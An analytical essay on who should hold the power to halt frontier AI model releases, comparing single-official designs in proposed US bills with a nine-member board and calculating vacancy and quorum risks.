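The FRONTIER Act, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026, definitions). Nothing else in the bill establishes the office, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a blog post on the July text. The quoted phrase sets no term, no grounds for removal and no deadline for filling a vacancy, so by default the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at will. A replacement would not need the Senate's approval, unlike the department's other under secretaries.

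According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary would write safety requirements for developers, receive their incident reports and license the private organisations that assess them. The Secretary would have the power to suspend a model, in consultation with the Under Secretary. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

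The Commerce Secretary could also block a release under the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, described a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. The president appoints the Secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at any time. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service listed on 3 December, would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues describe no commission, quorum or vacancy rule in any of the three, and a regulator inside a department normally answers to the department's secretary.

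Other proposals follow the same pattern. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoint one director for a federal AI center. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as reported in Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

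A single official cannot deadlock and can act within hours, which is valuable when a model is already causing harm, but nobody else has to agree to the official's decisions. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, LawAI, a legal research group, objected that the company had no due process, whether or not the decision was wise. A single appointment is also enough to capture such an office.

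If the office is empty, new models might have to wait under the MONITOR Act until someone could approve them. Under the other two bills, a release could probably go ahead unless the Secretary intervened. A staff shortage can have the same effect as a vacancy. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of another proposed framework, notes that the framework would let developers release a model if government evaluators missed their deadline. The July FRONTIER Act authorized no money for its new office, whereas an earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for the existing federal AI center.

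In its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan defended that earlier draft partly on the ground that state attorneys general would share enforcement, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Having several enforcers helps when one of them neglects an existing rule, but not when the one official who writes the rules writes weak ones. A board makes several people responsible for writing the rules, but vacancies can then stop it from deciding at all.

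### How often vacancies stop a board

Suppose that each seat on a board is empty 20 per cent of the time, and that one vacancy does not make another more likely. Seats would be empty that often if members served four years on average and each seat then took a year to fill. The 20 per cent rate is not especially pessimistic, since Anthropic's trust, going by its announced changes, has had roughly 30 per cent of its seats empty since September 2023.

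A five-seat board with a quorum of three cannot act when three, four or five seats are empty. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five are empty, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. The three probabilities are:

- three seats empty: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- four seats empty: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- five seats empty: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

They add up to 0.0579, so the board cannot act about 5.8 per cent of the time, or three weeks a year. The same method gives the other figures in the third column below.

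| Authorized seats | Members needed | Time unable to act | Time unable to act after three members leave together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 34% |
| 9 | 6 | 8.6% | 74% |
| 5 | 4 | 26.3% | 100% |

Extra seats make a board less likely to be unable to act, but a higher voting threshold can cancel the benefit. A nine-seat board that needs six votes is unable to act more often than a five-seat board that needs three. A five-seat board that needs four votes is unable to act more often than a single official whose post is empty 20 per cent of the time.

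In the last column, members no longer leave independently. Three resign over the same dispute and have not yet been replaced, while each of the other seats is still empty 20 per cent of the time. If all the other seats are filled, a five-seat board cannot act, but a nine-seat board still has six members, one more than a majority quorum. When the 20 per cent vacancy rate is included, the nine-seat board lacks that quorum about a third of the time, so the 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to a crisis.

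Filling vacancies quickly helps the board more than adding seats. If each seat stays empty for 11 weeks instead of a year, it is vacant about 5 per cent of the time. The nine-seat board then has fewer than six members 0.06 per cent of the time, down from 8.6 per cent. If three members leave together, the board falls short of a quorum of five about 3 per cent of the time, instead of 34 per cent.

### Three appointing institutions

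A board designed around these figures could have nine seats and the power to halt the release of a frontier model. A company would notify the board 30 days before a release and could go ahead after that unless the board had voted to halt the release.

The board also needs a legal standard for using this power, and the July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is a usable one. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

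A private trust could own the board, and AI companies could accept its authority by contract. The board would lack a government regulator's legal force, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the members of a federal commission at will. The main rules would be as follows.

| Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Three outside institutions appoint three members each | No institution answers for the whole board |
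| Members serve one six-year term, and each institution replaces one member every two years | Experienced members have to leave, and poor ones may stay for years |
| A member whose term has ended may stay for up to 120 days | Someone with an expired mandate can cast a decisive vote |
| Each institution names one alternate, who can fill one of its vacant seats for up to 120 days | Alternates need pay, vetting and access to secrets, though most will rarely serve |
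| If an institution leaves a seat unfilled for 90 days, a reserve appointer has 30 days to fill it | A fourth institution gains power when another is slow |
| With fewer than five sitting members, the board cannot vote, and only the filling of seats continues | Companies with releases pending have to wait |
| Removing a member takes proof of serious misconduct and seven votes, and the member stays until a replacement arrives | A member who deserves dismissal may keep voting |

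The three institutions might be a national academy of sciences, an association of universities and a panel of retired judges. AI companies would have no say in the appointments, because directors who join during a chief executive's tenure tend to supervise that chief executive less strictly.

The reserve appointer would normally have no seats of its own. If one of the three regular institutions filled another's seat instead, that institution would have four appointees on the board, enough to halt a release by themselves under the voting rules below.

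The 90-day deadline would start when a term ended or a seat fell vacant, even if the old member or an alternate was still serving. The two appointers would have 120 days in total, and holdover would let the old member stay on just long enough for both to act. This limit would keep the board from relying for years on members whose terms have ended, as the Federal Election Commission does. Alternates would cover deaths and sudden resignations, when the old member can't stay on.

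Sitting members would have no part in filling vacancies, so a few remaining members could not choose their colleagues. Two trustees at Anthropic may sometimes have been able to do this. The 30-day clock on new releases would stop whenever the board had fewer than five members, so a company could not wait for the board to collapse and then release its model.

### Four votes to halt, six to lift

Four votes would halt a release, six would lift a halt and seven would amend the rules. These numbers would stay fixed however many seats were empty.

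The number of votes needed to halt a release and the number needed to lift a halt must add up to more than nine, the size of the board. If four votes could halt a release and five could lift the halt, four members could impose one and the other five could remove it the same day. If lifting a halt takes six votes, those six must include at least one of the four who imposed it, provided the board's membership has not changed. At least one member therefore has to change their mind before the model can be released.

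Other pairs of thresholds satisfy the same condition. Requiring one vote to halt and nine to lift the halt would let a single member block a model indefinitely. Three to halt and seven to lift would let one institution's appointees halt a release alone. Five for each would give equal weight to a mistaken halt and a mistaken release, although only a release can be irreversible.

Requiring four votes to impose a halt and six to lift it suits a board whose three appointing institutions each choose three members. A halt needs support from the appointees of at least two institutions, and the appointees of any two can lift it if they all agree. An amendment needs seven votes, so at least one must come from each institution. Amendments would not apply to sitting members' terms, which rules out a retroactive term limit like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

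The drawback is that four members can keep a model off the market against the wishes of the other five. They would only have to publish their reasons, leaving out any dangerous details. A company that lost a year's sales to a mistaken halt would have a fair complaint.

| Sitting members | Refusals that prevent a halt | Votes that keep an existing halt in place |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
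| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | No votes needed |
| 4 or fewer | The board cannot vote, and new releases wait | No votes needed |

A company that wants to release a new model gains from the first four vacancies. With nine members sitting, it needs six to refuse a halt, but with five sitting it needs only two. A fifth vacancy stops the release altogether. If the company is already under a halt, every vacancy hurts it, because the six votes needed to lift the halt become harder to find.

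If each seat is empty 20 per cent of the time, the board will be unable to impose a halt 2.0 per cent of the time, because it will have fallen below its five-member floor. It will be unable to lift a halt 8.6 per cent of the time and unable to amend its rules 26 per cent of the time. The power to halt should be the one lost least often, because the board's most urgent job is to stop a dangerous release.

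### Three shocks

Suppose seven of the nine members resign on the same day, roughly the proportion that left Axon's ethics board. Seven departures must include appointees of all three institutions, so all three alternates can step in, immediately bringing the board back to five members. Four of the five can halt a release, but even all five cannot lift a halt until another seat is filled. The appointers have 120 days to fill the remaining seats. If the alternates resign too, the two remaining members cannot hold a vote, and releases must wait until the board can vote again.

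A smaller walkout could do more harm. If the four members who most want a halt resign before voting, two or three alternates replace them. Even if every alternate favours a halt, they need a vote from at least one of the five members who stayed, and they may not get it. Members who plan to resign in protest should therefore vote first. The halt would then stay in force after they left, until six of the remaining members and replacements agreed to lift it.

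Suppose one institution refuses to make appointments, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization. Because terms are staggered, it gives up one seat every two years. The departing member can stay while the reserve appointer chooses a successor, so the seat need never be empty. After six years at most, the reserve appointer will have chosen three of the nine members.

If two institutions refuse to appoint members, the reserve appointer will eventually have chosen six of the nine, enough to impose or lift any halt. If all three institutions and the reserve appointer refuse, the board will shrink from nine members to six and then to three. It will stop voting within about four and a half years, and possibly in little more than two. Releases would then be frozen and nobody could unfreeze them, so the companies would at least have a strong reason to press for appointments.

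The hardest test is a hostile authority that gains the power to remove members, perhaps through a new law. It could get a model released by removing only some of them. Suppose five of the nine members favour a halt and four oppose it. Removing two of the five leaves seven members, only three of whom favour a halt. The board still has a quorum, so the clock keeps running and the release goes ahead after 30 days. Removing all nine would be less effective, because the clock would stop.

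Under the board's rules, the two removed members would keep their votes until replacements arrived. A court might not enforce that against a government, and probably would not if the board were a federal agency. The institutions could appoint replacements, but the authority could remove those too. Stopping the clock after every disputed removal would make removing members less useful to someone who wanted a release, but it would also give anyone who wanted a delay a reason to start a dispute.

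### Where the design still fails

Anyone who captured two appointing institutions would choose two members at each two-yearly change. If nobody left early, they could hold six seats, enough to control the board, after the third change, at least four years after the capture. This delay helps, since a single official can be replaced in a day, but it doesn't protect the board permanently. The institutions may also be less separate than they look if they depend on the same government or donors for money.

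The board has no power over models that a company uses internally, and accidents can happen before release. The Secretary's emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act could cover training and internal use. A single official has an advantage here over nine part-time members. The design could combine the two by letting the official suspend a model at once, with the order lapsing after 14 days unless four board members confirmed it. If the board had too few members to vote, the order would stay in force until the board could vote. That would give the official a motive to keep seats empty, so the reserve appointer would need to be independent of the official.

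Rules about seats also cannot guarantee funding. Nine members and three alternates would need staff, secure offices and computing power to check a company's tests. If companies fund the board through yearly contributions, they can weaken it without changing its membership, as Meta could by not renewing the Oversight Board's funding. An endowment would avoid this, but a donor would have to give a large sum to a body that might later halt the donor's product.

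A company could also break its contract, and a court might act too late to stop the release. If most of the company's staff threatened to leave over a halt, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's dismissal, six members might vote to lift the halt even though the model was no safer.

A law that made the board compulsory would solve the contract problem but might bring the board back under government control. For example, the July FRONTIER Act would let private organisations assess AI companies, but each would need a licence from the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on certain findings, such as that the organisation's methods had become obsolete. If the nine-member board depended on a similar licence, one official could stop its work by revoking the licence, without removing any members.
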